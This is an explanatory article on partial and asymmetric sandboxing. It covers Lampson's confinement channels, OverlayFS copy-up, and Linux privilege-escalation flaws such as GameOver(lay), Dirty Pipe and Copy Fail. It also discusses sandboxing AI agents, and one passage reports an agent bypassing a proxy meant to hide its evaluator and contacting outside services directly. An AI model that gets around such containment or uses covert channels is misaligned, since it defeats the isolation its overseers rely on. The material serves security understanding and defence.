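# Partial and asymmetric sandboxing of software and AI agents

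## What does it mean for a sandbox to be partial or asymmetric?

In computer security, a sandbox is an environment meant to limit what a program can read, change or reach outside it. People use sandboxes to run software they do not fully trust. Web browsers run each page's code in one, and AI developers use them to run the commands an AI agent writes. Hardly any sandbox cuts a program off completely, because a program that can read nothing and affect nothing is useless. Sandboxing is partial when it contains some of a program's operations and lets others through. It is asymmetric when it treats opposite directions differently, such as by letting a program read files it cannot change. Both partial and asymmetric sandboxing can be sensible designs or mistakes.

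### Processes, kernels and channels

A process is a running program. An ordinary process has its own memory but cannot control the disk or network card directly. To use files, the network or more memory, it must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Hardware enforces this separation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a simple version, in which a processor register holds the lowest memory address the running program may use and the number of locations available beyond it. The processor checks every memory reference against these two numbers, and only the supervisor, an older name for the kernel, can change them.

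A process needs system calls for almost everything it does to the outside world, so they are an obvious place to put a check. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) explains how a sandbox called Janus did this. When a sandboxed process tried to open a file, a hook in the kernel put the process to sleep and notified a separate monitoring program, which checked the request against a written policy. If the policy allowed the request, the kernel carried it out as usual. Otherwise, the process got an error.

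Containers and virtual machines work on a larger scale. A container is a group of processes that share the host computer's kernel but have a separate view of the system, such as their own files. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a microVM is a small VM that starts quickly. Microsoft's *Containers vs. virtual machines*, a guide for server administrators, says that a VM is the stronger security boundary and provides "complete isolation" from the host. This isolation covers the host and the other VMs on it, but a VM with a network connection can still send data wherever the connection leads.

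Such a connection is a channel, meaning any route by which a program can affect or learn about something outside its sandbox. Files, shared memory and services that several programs use are channels too.

### Containment as a table

A sandbox can be described as a table with a row for each pair of channel and operation, such as "files, write" or "network, send". Each row records how the sandbox handles that operation, and the handling can differ from row to row. The sandbox can block the operation, redirect it to a private copy, pass it through to the real resource, or filter it through an intermediary that checks it, such as a proxy that forwards requests only to approved websites.

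Suppose that someone downloads a free photo organiser and wants to try it safely. Here are two sandboxes for the job.

| Channel and operation | Sandbox A | Sandbox B |
|---|---|---|
| Read the user's files | Passed through | Passed through |
| Change or delete the user's files | Redirected to a private copy | Redirected to a private copy |
| Send data to the internet | Blocked | Passed through |

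In both cases the user can truthfully say that the organiser "is sandboxed". In A, the worst it can do through these three rows is spoil a copy, which the user throws away. In B, it can read the user's tax returns and send them to a stranger, and throwing away the copy does not undo that. The sandboxes differ in one cell, but the harm in B depends on two, so judging the rows one at a time is not enough. Reading would do little damage if the organiser had no way to send what it read, and sending would do less damage if it had nothing private to read.

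The file rows of this example follow a real design from *One-way Isolation* (2005), in which Sun, Liang and colleagues built an environment for trying out untrusted software and system updates. Programs inside it could read the host's files, but their changes stayed in a private area until the user reviewed them and either discarded them or committed them to the real system. The host's protection therefore depends as much on the user's decision as on redirecting the changes, because committing them alters the host's own files.

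They preferred redirecting writes to blocking them because blocking breaks most programs. A program that writes a file and reads it back needs to get the same contents, so once the sandbox has redirected a write, it must also send later reads of that file to the copy. Overlay file systems apply this idea to whole directory trees. They let other reads through so that a program can use the host's real settings and libraries and behave as it would outside the sandbox. A VM also protects the host, but it generally hides the host from the program.

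One-way isolation does not protect secrecy. Saltzer and Schroeder divide security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of it, and denial of use to the people entitled to it. One-way isolation defends against modification, and Sun and colleagues note that their concern is integrity, not confidentiality. Even an operation classed as a read can send information out. Sun and colleagues class a query to a name server, the service that turns internet names into addresses, as a read, and that query does leave the server unchanged, but it also sends the server whatever name the program chose to ask about.

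*The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, classifies isolation in tests of AI agents along three axes: tooling (which tools the model has, and whether it can run code), host (whether it can escape to or compromise the machine running the sandbox) and network (which outside systems it can reach). An agent in a strong VM with an open internet connection would be well isolated on the host axis but poorly isolated on the network axis.

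### Why containment is uneven

An operation can get through a sandbox for three reasons: the designers deliberately allowed it because the program needs it, nobody dealt with it, or a mechanism that should cover it has a bug. Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a program restrict itself and the processes it starts. The kernel's documentation of the feature, *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), describes examples of all three.

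The sample policy in the documentation lets a program read and execute the files in one system directory and refuses the other kinds of file access that it covers, but its network rules include a deliberate exception so that the program can look up internet names. Anyone who reads the policy can see the exception and argue about it. The exception is broader than its purpose requires, because Landlock's network rules specify a port number, which conventionally identifies a type of service, and not a particular machine. It therefore allows traffic to that port on any machine.

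Landlock's coverage has grown but remains incomplete. Until version 3 of its interface, it could not block truncation, which means cutting a file short, possibly to nothing. On older kernels, a program that a policy barred from writing to a file could therefore still empty it, if the system's ordinary permissions allowed that. Landlock could not control UDP, one of the two main protocols for sending data across the internet, until version 10. As of October 2026, it still cannot restrict some other operations, such as changing a file's owner or permissions.

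Gaps of this kind result partly from the choice of default. A Landlock policy has to list the kinds of access it handles, and with one exception the kernel does not restrict kinds that the list omits. Salaün explains that otherwise a system update could make existing sandboxes stricter and break applications. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend the opposite default, in which a system refuses anything not expressly permitted. They argue that a mistake then tends to show up quickly as an unwanted refusal, while a mistake in a list of exclusions tends to allow access and may go unnoticed in normal use. Landlock's newer rules for capabilities, the separate powers into which Linux divides an administrator's authority, are closer to this advice. A policy that handles capabilities denies any that a later kernel adds until a rule allows them.

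The documentation also lists a bug that could let some renames and links widen a program's access. Landlock is supposed to stop a program from gaining rights over a file by renaming or linking it into a different directory. The check went wrong for directories that had ended up outside a bind mount, which makes one directory tree appear at a second place. The corrected kernel takes into account the rights attached to both the directory's own tree and the mount.

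The remedy depends on the cause. A bug needs a fix, and incomplete coverage needs a new check or a policy that refuses by default. For a deliberate opening, someone has to judge whether the program needs that much access or could work with a filter instead. People can find a deliberate opening by reading the policy, a gap in coverage by comparing the policy with everything the system can do, and a bug by testing or inspecting the mechanism.

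Some cases are hard to classify. Sun and colleagues let sandboxed programs use the X server, which manages windows on the screen. They say that such programs should not really have unrestricted access to it, but that their implementation could not police it. This is therefore a gap in coverage that they knew about and accepted, though it looks like a design choice from the policy alone.

### Lampson's confinement problem

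It is hard to list all the rows the table needs. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) is the classic statement of this difficulty. Lampson imagines a customer who runs somebody else's program, called a service, on the customer's own data. Access controls can keep the service away from everything the customer has not granted, but they do not stop it from passing on the data it legitimately received. The confinement problem is to constrain a program so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. Lampson observes that a leak generally leaves no evidence, whereas bad work by the service at least produces wrong answers.

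He sorts the possible leaks into three types of channel:

- Storage channels are any storage maintained by the kernel that the confined program can write and an unconfined program can read, at once or later. A file in the owner's directory is the plainest example.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the service has to produce anyway. Lampson's example is the bill, which the owner must see and in which the service can encode data. Restricting the form of the bill cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but not to zero.
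- Covert channels are effects that nobody intended as communication. A program that varies its balance of computing and disk use changes the performance of the machine, and another program can observe the change. The signal is noisy, but suitable encoding can get a message through reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

(Later writers often count storage channels as covert too.)

An asymmetric sandbox that lets a program read files but blocks every write can still leak information through one of Lampson's storage channels. Some systems do not let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading. On such a system, the confined program can signal to an outsider by holding a file open or closing it, because the outsider can tell which by trying to write to the file. Lampson's remedy is a form of redirection: when another program wants to write, the kernel gives the confined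 reader a private copy, so the writer can't tell that anyone was reading. Formal rules for one-way flow have to account for side effects of reading like this one.

Lampson also says that total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would be sufficient for confinement, but he dismisses it as impractical because even ordinary input and output involve the kernel. A weaker rule, transitivity, lets a confined program call any program that is either trustworthy or also confined. For legitimate and covert channels he proposes masking, in which the customer determines what goes into them, as a buyer does by stating the price on a purchase order. The kernel must then enforce those choices, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity. Where that is too inefficient, the customer can settle for limiting how much information a covert channel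 can carry.

All of this depends on knowing the channels. Lampson thought their number was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and doubted that any rigorous method would identify all of them in a system of even moderate complexity. A containment table can therefore omit a channel even if every entry in it is correct.

### Complete mediation and the unguarded route

For the channels that designers do know about, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation sets the standard: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and the checks must work during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal running. Saltzer and Schroeder are also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the authority may have changed since. Linux does this with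 files, checking permission to read or write when a program opens a file and not at each later read or write. Landlock's file restrictions likewise do not apply to files that the program opened before the sandbox took effect.

Mediation also fails when a program can reach one resource by two routes and the sandbox checks only one of them. Garfinkel found that sandboxing tools carefully checked the direct routes to the file system, such as the system calls that open or rename files, but often left indirect routes unchecked. A program that isn't allowed to open any file can still cause one to be created by crashing, if the system saves a record of the crash. It may also get a file's contents by having a more privileged program fetch them. Both routes bypass the check on opening files, even when that check works correctly.

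Overlay file systems combine two layers of files into a single merged view, so a program can reach the same file by two routes. Landlock treats the layers and the merged view as separate sets of files, so restricting one does not restrict the other. Salaün advises thinking only about which directories a program should have access to. A policy that lists what to allow keeps forgotten routes closed, whereas a list of what to forbid would leave them open. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a similar case on a network, in which an agent identified the institute by bypassing a proxy designed to hide its name and connecting directly to outside services.

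It helps to put the check as close to the resource as possible, where the routes converge, and to remove routes that no program needs. Neither measure is enough when two programs cooperate. Garfinkel gives the example of two sandboxed processes, one with access to sensitive data but not the network, the other with access to the network but not the data. If they can communicate by any means, the data can get out even though neither process has both kinds of access. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, the process with network access would have to give up that access before it could receive anything from the process with the data.

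## How does an overlay file system contain changes, and where has that failed?

An overlay file system merges a lower directory tree, which holds the originals, with an upper tree, which collects the changes. Programs work in a third directory, the merged one, where each name leads to something in the upper or lower tree. Container software such as Docker uses Linux's overlay file system, OverlayFS, to run many containers from one set of files. According to CrowdStrike's *New Container Exploit*, a container's image (the packaged set of files it starts from) serves as a read-only lower layer, and the container has its own writable layer on top.

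In the containment table's terms, an overlay passes reads through and redirects writes. Writes include changing a file's contents, deleting it, renaming it and altering its permissions. OverlayFS needs a different mechanism for each, so an implementation can contain one and miss another.

### Reads and copy-up

*Overlay Filesystem*, Neil Brown's kernel documentation, says that when a program looks up a name in the merged directory, the kernel looks for it in both trees. If only one tree has the name, the program gets that entry. If both have a file of that name, the program gets the upper file and the lower one is hidden. If both have a directory of that name, the kernel merges the two lists of names but takes the owner, permissions and other attributes from the upper directory alone.

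When a process reads a file that exists only in the lower tree, the overlay opens that file without copying it. A new sandbox can therefore start quickly and use little disk space, however large the image is.

The kernel makes a private copy when a program first asks for access that could change the file. This is called copy-up, and it has four steps:

1. The kernel makes sure that the file's directory exists in the upper tree, and creates it and any parent directories if it doesn't.
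2. It creates a new file there with the same owner, permissions and modification time as the original.
3. It copies the contents.
4. It copies the extended attributes, which are named pieces of extra information attached to a file.

After that, the program works directly on the upper file, and the overlay is barely involved. The lower file does not change.

A request for write access triggers copy-up, so a program that opens a file for both reading and writing causes a copy even if it never changes anything. A bug that lets a program alter a file it opened only for reading, as the Linux flaw Dirty Pipe did in 2022, is more dangerous because nothing triggers the copy.

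### Deletions, renames and permissions

OverlayFS records a deletion with a whiteout, a special entry in the upper tree with the same name as the deleted file. When the kernel finds a whiteout, it ignores that name in the lower tree and hides the whiteout too. The file disappears from the merged directory but remains in the lower tree. This protects the original, but someone who deletes a password file inside a container to keep it secret may not realize that the file is still in the image.

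The kernel also marks some directories as opaque, which makes lookups ignore the lower directory of the same name. Suppose a program deletes a directory and then creates an empty one with the same name. The kernel normally merges directories that share a name, so without the mark, the old files would reappear in the new directory.

To rename a file from the lower tree, the kernel copies it up, gives the copy the new name and leaves a whiteout at the old one. Doing the same for a directory could mean copying thousands of files. Brown describes two ways of handling this. By default, the kernel rejects the rename with the error that programs get when they try to move something between file systems. Most programs can cope with this error. For example, the standard Linux command for moving files responds by copying the whole directory tree. Alternatively, an administrator can turn on redirection.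 The kernel then creates the directory in the upper tree without its contents, attaches an attribute that records where the original is, and renames the new directory. Later lookups follow the recorded path to find the contents.

Changing a file's permissions or owner normally causes a full copy-up, which is wasteful for a large file whose contents haven't changed. OverlayFS therefore has an optional feature that copies only the metadata, such as the file's owner and permissions. The merged file then takes its metadata from the upper layer and its contents from the lower layer until a program opens it for writing.

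A file can have several names, called hard links, and creating a hard link also requires copy-up. If a file in the lower tree already has several names, copying it up under one name separates it from the others, so a program that edits it under that name will find the old contents under the others. An administrator can prevent this by turning on a feature that keeps track of the names.

### A worked example

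The photo organiser from the earlier example now runs in a container. The container image contains the program, its settings and a few other files. The user has also shared a folder of photos from the host for the program to organise. The table lists six things the organiser does.

| Action | What the kernel does | What changes outside the container |
|---|---|---|
| Edits its settings file | Copies the file to the upper layer and applies the edit to the copy | Nothing |
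| Deletes a help file | Puts a whiteout with the file's name in the upper layer | Nothing |
| Renames a log file | Copies the file up under the new name and leaves a whiteout at the old one | Nothing |
| Changes the permissions on a script | Copies up the script, or only its metadata, and changes the permissions there | Nothing |
| Rotates a photo in the shared folder | Writes to the host's own file | The user's photo changes |
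| Sends a request to a website | Sends the request over the network | The website receives whatever the request contains |

Removing the container deletes its upper layer, including the first four changes. The photo stays rotated and the website still has what it received, but neither result is a malfunction of the overlay. The photo is in a shared folder, which, as CrowdStrike explains, behaves like a separate disk attached to the container and lies outside the container's layer. The data sent to the website also remains because OverlayFS does not handle network traffic.

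The user could close the first opening by sharing the folder read-only, which would block the rotation, or by putting a second overlay over the folder, which would redirect the rotation. Closing the second opening requires a control on the network.

### Two permission checks for each access

A program asks for a file in the merged directory, but the real file is in one of the layers, where different permissions may apply. Each time, OverlayFS therefore checks whether the program's user may access the merged file, and whether the mounter, the process that set up the overlay, could carry out the real operation on the underlying file. The kernel stores the mounter's credentials (its identity and powers) for the second check when it mounts the overlay, which makes it available as a directory.

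Brown gives three principles that the checks should satisfy, using capitals for their strength:

- A permission check SHOULD give the same result before and after copy-up.
- The task that creates the overlay MUST NOT gain additional privileges by doing so.
- A task MAY gain privileges through the overlay that it would not have if it went to the layers directly.

The SHOULD rule can fail if the mounter's stored credentials don't permit an operation on one of the layers, though they normally do.

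The MAY is more surprising in a tool that people use for sandboxing. Suppose the lower layer is on a network file server whose own rules forbid a user to read a file, but the permissions recorded on the file allow it. Through the overlay, the kernel checks the user against the recorded permissions, then reads the file with the mounter's credentials, which the server accepts. The user gets a file that the server would have refused. Brown compares mounting an overlay to copying the entire lower tree, permissions included, and letting people use the copy. The resulting permissions should be the same, and only the time of copying differs. An administrator who mounts an overlay over private files should consider who can read the result, because the overlay protects the originals from changes but may make them easier to read.

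### Where an overlay differs from an ordinary file system

Brown lists three cases in which OverlayFS does not follow POSIX, the standard for how systems like Linux should behave:

- Reading a file in the lower layer does not update its record of when someone last read it.
- A program can map a file into its memory and read it there. If it maps a lower file that it opened only for reading, it will not see later changes to that file, because those changes go to the upper copy.
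- Linux normally refuses to let anyone write to a program file while it is running. OverlayFS does not refuse if the running file is in the lower layer.

These are mostly side effects of redirection, and the last is fairly harmless to the running program because the write goes to a copy. The missing access times also help a little with confinement. If reading a lower file updated its access time, a sandboxed program could signal to someone outside by choosing which files to read. This would be a storage channel of the kind Lampson described.

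In the documentation, Brown also advises against using metadata-only copies with layers from an untrusted source. Such a copy can have an attribute that names the lower file that supplies its contents, so someone who prepares a layer could point it to a file they should not be able to read. On a local system only an administrator can normally set these attributes, but a layer on a USB stick could arrive with them already set. For a similar reason, it is less secure to make the kernel follow recorded redirections even when the redirection feature is off.

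fs-verity offers some protection here. When the kernel makes a metadata-only copy, it can store a digest, a short value calculated from the lower file's contents. If the contents later stop matching the digest, access fails with an error. If the upper layer is fully trusted, this allows an untrusted lower layer to supply file contents safely.

An overlay keeps the programs inside it from altering the originals, but it does not stop the host from altering them. Nobody should change the lower or upper tree directly while an overlay is using it. Brown says the overlay's behaviour is then undefined, though it will not crash or deadlock. Changing the lower tree between uses is allowed only if the overlay has never used certain features, including redirection and metadata-only copies, because the upper layer may depend on exactly what was underneath. Several containers often share the same lower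 layer, so one change on the host can affect all of them.

### How copy-up gave away privilege

The most serious overlay flaws of recent years occurred when the kernel copied privileges along with a file, not when it sent file contents to the wrong place.

Linux can attach privilege to a program file in two main ways. A setuid file runs with the authority of its owner, whoever starts it, so a setuid file owned by root, the administrator account, runs as root. File capabilities give the running program only some of root's powers. When an ordinary user copies either kind of file, the copy does not normally keep its privileges. In copy-up, however, the kernel makes the copy and tries to preserve the file's owner, permissions and attributes, so it must check which privileges are still legitimate in the new location.

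User namespaces make this harder. A user namespace gives a group of processes its own set of user identities, so someone with no special rights on the machine can be root inside the namespace and run containers without an administrator. This inner root's powers should apply only inside the namespace. For example, an inner root may put capabilities on a file, but the kernel records which namespace they belong to, and they have no effect elsewhere.

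Ubuntu, Canonical's version of Linux, let ordinary users mount overlays inside user namespaces before the main Linux kernel did. Canonical disclosed in *Ubuntu Linux kernel overlayfs fs caps privilege escalation* (Beattie, 2021) that this had created a vulnerability, CVE-2021-3493. Ubuntu's OverlayFS did not properly check file capabilities against user namespaces, so a user without privileges could gain them. A fix in version 5.10 of the main kernel moved the step that ties capabilities to a namespace into the general function for setting a file's attributes, so that kernel code calling that function could no longer skip the step. Beattie concluded that the main kernel was not affected, because it did not let ordinary users mount overlays until version 5.11.

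The main kernel gained its own copy-up flaw, CVE-2023-0386, in version 5.11. It concerned files on a disk mounted with the "nosuid" option, which makes the kernel ignore setuid marks. Administrators use this option for storage whose contents they do not control. As Tenable (2023) describes it, the flaw was in how a user could copy a privileged file from such a mount to another. The file's contents were correctly copied to the upper layer, but its setuid mark was copied too, and the kernel obeyed it there. The cause was a mistake in translating user identities between namespaces. Copy-up went ahead even if the file's owner had no counterpart in the namespace where the overlay was mounted. According to the description of the fix in TU Dortmund's *Commit Graph*, a mirror of the kernel's change history, copy-up now fails if the owner or group is invalid, and the problem originated in the change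 that first allowed unprivileged mounts.

Kernel developers released this fix in early 2023, but it protects only machines that have installed it. In June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the vulnerability to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025).

### A harmless exception that became a hole

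The fix for CVE-2023-0386 dealt only with a file's owner, which led researchers at the cloud security company Wiz to wonder whether file capabilities could get round it. On Ubuntu they could. Wiz's *GameOver(lay)* describes the two flaws that allowed this, CVE-2023-2640 and CVE-2023-32629. In both, copy-up made capabilities that should have counted only inside a user namespace valid on the whole machine. Ordinary copy-up and metadata-only copy-up are separate mechanisms, and each had one of the flaws.

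The cause is a change that Ubuntu made to OverlayFS in January 2018. OverlayFS stores its own metadata, such as opaque marks and redirections, in extended attributes that only a real administrator may write, so an ordinary user's overlay would fail as soon as it had to record any. Ubuntu solved this by making an OverlayFS helper function set attributes through an internal kernel function with no permission checks. Wiz considers that the change posed no risk at the time.

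In December 2020 the main kernel's developers moved the namespace step into the general function, where the routes converge. Ubuntu's helper did not call that function, so it bypassed the new protection as well as the old permission checks. This left one vulnerable route open in Ubuntu. In April 2022 further changes to OverlayFS in the main kernel opened another.

None of these changes looks careless on its own. Ubuntu's developers made an exception for the overlay's bookkeeping, and the main kernel's developers strengthened a function that they could reasonably expect everyone to use. Only the combination created the vulnerability. It violated Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation, because Ubuntu's exception to one check also bypassed another that was added later.

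Wiz estimated that the flaws affected 40% of Ubuntu cloud workloads, but did not explain how it reached that figure. The estimate covers exposed workloads, not successful attacks. An attacker would first have needed a way to run programs on the machine, so Wiz thought remote exploitation was unlikely. But published exploits for the 2021 flaw worked unchanged on the 2023 flaws. Running those exploits against each new Ubuntu kernel would probably have revealed the problem much earlier.

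Ubuntu published fixes in July 2023. According to the changelog on Launchpad, Ubuntu's development site, Ubuntu removed the 2018 exception, so OverlayFS used the general function again. It also made the exception unnecessary by having overlays that users mount inside a user namespace keep their notes in a different group of attributes, which ordinary users are allowed to write.

### The same flaws return in 2026

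Ubuntu's 5.15 kernel, the standard kernel for the long-term release 22.04, still contained the 2018 exception in early 2026. The exception alone was not necessarily a problem, as long as the unchecked helper handled only the overlay's own notes. Ubuntu's vulnerability tracker at one point listed 22.04 as not vulnerable to CVE-2023-2640.

Kernel developers regularly backport improvements, copying them from new kernels into older ones that they still maintain. One backport to version 5.15 was a cleanup patch by Amir Goldstein that made OverlayFS use its helper functions consistently when reading or setting attributes. The patch was partly meant to prepare for an unrelated feature, and some of the code it replaced had called the general functions directly only to reduce debugging output. The patch was safe in the main kernel, but in Ubuntu's kernel it sent file capabilities through the unchecked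 helper, and both flaws became exploitable. Massimiliano Pellizzer identified this backport as the cause in his patch of April 2026.

The repair made the same two changes that Ubuntu had made to other kernels in 2023. *CVE-2023-2640 and CVE-2023-32629* (Pellizzer, 2026), the letter that accompanied it, warns that existing overlays may contain notes in the old group of attributes, which could cause problems after the update. Container software that runs with real administrator rights is unaffected. Pellizzer tested the repair against several known exploits, and Mehmet Basaran of Canonical applied it on 10 April. Ubuntu's *USN-8255-1* (2026) announced updated kernels for 22.04 and 20.04 on 7 May, and its *USN-8439-1* (2026) announced a variant for Oracle's cloud on 16 June.

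An operator who checked in 2024 that an Ubuntu 22.04 machine was safe from CVE-2023-2640 could therefore have become exposed by installing routine updates. An entry in a containment table may be correct for one kernel version and wrong for the next, even if nobody has changed the sandbox's configuration.

### Other overlay flaws of 2025 and 2026

Two flaws published in 2026 concern the overlay's second permission check, which uses the mounter's credentials. Tenable's *CVE-2026-46054* (2026) describes a failure in SELinux, a Linux feature that enforces an administrator's access rules in addition to ordinary permissions. SELinux was supposed to check both the merged file and the underlying one, but it did not do so properly when a program mapped a file into memory or later changed that memory's permissions. The repair adds the missing check on the underlying file during mapping and keeps the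 information the kernel needs to check later changes.

The other flaw, CVE-2026-68448, affected a Linux system call that copies data between files inside the kernel, when the files were on two overlays with different mounters. According to *CVE-2026-68448* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the kernel used the credentials of the destination's mounter for the whole copy, including the check on reading the source. It could refuse a copy that should have worked, or let someone read a file that the source overlay would have denied them. The kernel now checks the source with the source mounter's credentials. The developers did not fix the unnecessary refusals, since programs can fall back on an ordinary copy. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-68448* gives the flaw a preliminary severity score of 7 out of 10.

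This problem also began with a change to the kernel's general file-handling code. The change allowed copying between separate file systems and added restrictions for three that did not support it. OverlayFS was not one of the three, so it began to allow such copies even though its checks assumed a single mounter.

Both 2026 flaws resemble Garfinkel's indirect routes. Opening and reading a file in the usual way triggered the right checks, but a less common way of reaching the same contents did not. The 2026 flaws differ from the copy-up flaws in what they exposed. With CVE-2026-68448, a user could read data that should have been off limits, even though every change went to the proper layer.

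Other recent bugs were ordinary programming mistakes unrelated to redirection or permissions. OSV's *CVE-2025-21887* (2025) records a use-after-free error in OverlayFS, in which the kernel kept using memory after releasing it. NVD's *CVE-2025-37863 Detail* describes a kernel error that occurred because the kernel accepted a combination of layers it did not support. Because OverlayFS runs inside the kernel, such mistakes can affect the whole machine, not only the files in the overlay.

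### Restricting who can mount an overlay

Fixing one flaw does not stop anyone who can mount an overlay from exploiting the next. The copy-up attacks depended on ordinary users being able to create user namespaces, which Ubuntu has since made harder. Ubuntu 23.10 introduced a restriction through AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits individual programs according to written profiles. Canonical explained that the restriction was part of that release's AppArmor package, so older releases would not get it even with the newer kernel. Ubuntu 24.04 also used AppArmor this way, with a default for programs that had no profile of their own, according to a message archived by Openwall (2024).

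The security company Qualys found three ways to bypass the restriction. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* recommends additional settings against two of them. The developers plan to turn these settings on by default in future releases. They argue that the restriction still helps with programs that are properly confined, or that have no flaw that would let an attacker start a general-purpose command shell.

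A stricter remedy is to stop ordinary users from creating user namespaces. Wiz recommended this for machines that could not install the 2023 fixes. Debian and Ubuntu have a setting that restricts only ordinary users. According to the message that prompted the Openwall post, the setting available on other versions of Linux turns off user namespaces for everyone, so even administrators can no longer start containers that need them.

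## Why can a write reach shared files without going through the copy?

An overlay makes its private copy when a program asks for write access to a file. A write that reaches the file by some other route changes the original, which every other container on the machine may be using. Several flaws in the Linux kernel have allowed such writes. Most of them let a program change the kernel's in-memory copy of a file, and in the most recent cases the file on disk usually stayed unchanged.

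### The page cache

Disks are slow, so the kernel keeps the contents of recently used files in memory, in the page cache. It handles memory in pages, which are usually 4 kilobytes each. Kellermann explains in *The Dirty Pipe Vulnerability* that the kernel first copies a file's pages from disk into the cache, then gives programs the data from there. The pages stay in the cache until the kernel needs the memory for something else. A program can also map cached pages into its own memory to read them without another copy.

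Containers that start from the same image share its read-only lower layer. When two of them read a file that neither has changed, the overlay opens the same underlying file for both, so they share its cached pages in memory. This saves a lot of memory, since a hundred containers can use one cached copy of a system library. But anything that alters those pages alters the library for all of the containers and for any host program using the same file.

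When a program changes a file in the ordinary way, the kernel updates the cached page and marks it as dirty, meaning the version in memory is newer than the one on disk. The kernel later writes dirty pages to disk. It can discard a clean page at any time because it can reload it from disk.

The kernel can always write to the page cache. It enforces file permissions and read-only mounts, and performs copy-up, when a program opens or changes a file through the usual system calls. If a different part of the kernel gets a reference to a cached page and writes to it, the write bypasses all three. Copy-on-write therefore protects the original file only if every write goes through the code that makes the copy.

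### Dirty COW

Copy-on-write also works on single pages of memory. A program can create a private mapping of a file, which lets it read and change the contents without changing the file itself. Until the program writes to a page, it shares the cached page with other programs. When it writes, the kernel has to copy the page and then direct the write to the copy.

Dirty COW (CVE-2016-5195) was a race condition in this procedure, meaning the outcome depended on the timing of two operations. If the private copy disappeared at the wrong moment, the kernel could write to the shared page instead. Ubuntu's *CVE-2016-5195* (2016) describes the result as a write to a read-only memory mapping, which let ordinary users gain more privileges.

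The flaw was nine years old when Phil Oester discovered it. OHWR's *Fix dirty COW vulnerability in the linux kernel (CVE-2016-5195)*, a notice from an open hardware project, traces it to Linux 2.6.22, released in 2007. Linux 4.8.3 fixed it in October 2016, after attackers had started using it. The corrected kernel records that it has made the private copy and checks that it still has that copy before it writes.

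### Dirty Pipe

Max Kellermann, who works on web hosting software, found the next flaw after a customer complained in April 2021 that a log file would not decompress. After more complaints, he scanned the whole disk and found 37 damaged files from the previous three months, all with the same eight wrong bytes at the end. Those bytes were the start of a header that a different program produced when it sent the logs to customers. That program had permission to read the logs but not to write to them.

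The program used a pipe, which carries data from one process to another through pages of memory. The splice system call can avoid copying a file's data by putting a reference to the file's cached page into a pipe. If a program then sends a little more data, the kernel may add it to the last page in the pipe, but it must not do so if that page belongs to the page cache rather than to the pipe.

Two changes to the kernel together broke this rule. Code added in Linux 4.9 in 2016 created references to pages without setting their flags, which are markers that tell the kernel how to treat them. The references could keep flags left over from earlier use, but none of the flags did anything important at the time. Linux 5.8, in 2020, introduced a flag that permits adding data to a page. If this flag was left over, it could make the kernel write a program's data into the cached copy of a file.

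A program exploiting Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847) needed permission to read the target file and could not make it longer. But Kellermann found that the exploit worked even on files marked as unchangeable and on read-only mounts, including those of a CD-ROM, because writing to a pipe doesn't check file permissions. He reported it on 20 February 2022. Fixed kernels, which set the flags properly, came out three days later, and he published the details on 7 March.

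The kernel did not mark the altered pages as dirty, so most of the changes were lost when the pages left the cache. A change could still reach the disk if another process legitimately changed the same file and caused the kernel to save the page. Without such cases, Kellermann might never have had any damaged logs to investigate.

### Copy Fail

On 29 April 2026 the security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a flaw in the kernel code that encrypts and decrypts data for programs. Programs can pass a file's contents to this code by reference, again using splice. LWN's *A security bug in AEAD sockets* (2026) points out that these references point to the same physical pages that the kernel uses whenever anyone reads or runs the file.

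This was safe while the encryption code only read from those pages. In 2017, according to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), developers sped up some operations by using the same memory for input and output. The output area then included cached pages that a program was only allowed to read. One algorithm used that area as scratch space and wrote four bytes past the end of its result, into a cached page.

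CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, describes the consequences in *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026). An ordinary user could write four bytes of their choice into the cached copy of any file they could read, and could repeat the write to change more data. Unlike Dirty COW, the flaw did not depend on timing. Because the kernel runs programs from the cache, a user could become root by changing the cached copy of a setuid program.

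The fix puts the input and output in separate memory again, so the cached pages serve only as input. Theori reported the flaw on 23 March, and kernel developers committed the fix on 1 April, four weeks before the disclosure. The University of Toronto dates the flaw to Linux 4.14, released in 2017. CERT/CC names version 4.17 instead but also gives the year as 2017, which matches 4.14. Reports of attacks had appeared by the day after the disclosure.

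AI helped find Copy Fail. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at Theori, suspected that passing cached pages into the encryption code might be a neglected source of bugs. The company's AI-based tool, Xint Code, then searched all the kernel's cryptographic code in about an hour, and Copy Fail was the most serious bug it found.

### When reading becomes writing

Sandboxes often let programs read shared files directly but redirect or block writes. Dirty COW, Dirty Pipe and Copy Fail all bypassed this restriction by letting programs change files they only had permission to read. In the earlier example, the user could stop the photo organiser from rotating the original photos by sharing the folder read-only. On a kernel with Dirty Pipe or Copy Fail, the organiser could still have altered the cached photos.

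The table compares an ordinary edit with a Copy Fail write. Containers 1 and 2 run from the same image on one machine, and a program in container 1 changes a file from that image.

| | Ordinary edit | Copy Fail write |
|---|---|---|
| What container 1 reads | The changed file | The changed file |
| What container 2 reads | The original | The changed file |
| The image's file on disk | The original | The original |
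| After the altered pages leave the cache | Container 1 keeps its edit, and container 2 still has the original | Both containers read the original |

After a Copy Fail write from container 1, container 2 may be running altered code even though the image on disk looks unchanged. Ordinarily, an unchanged image on disk does mean that container 1 has not altered it.

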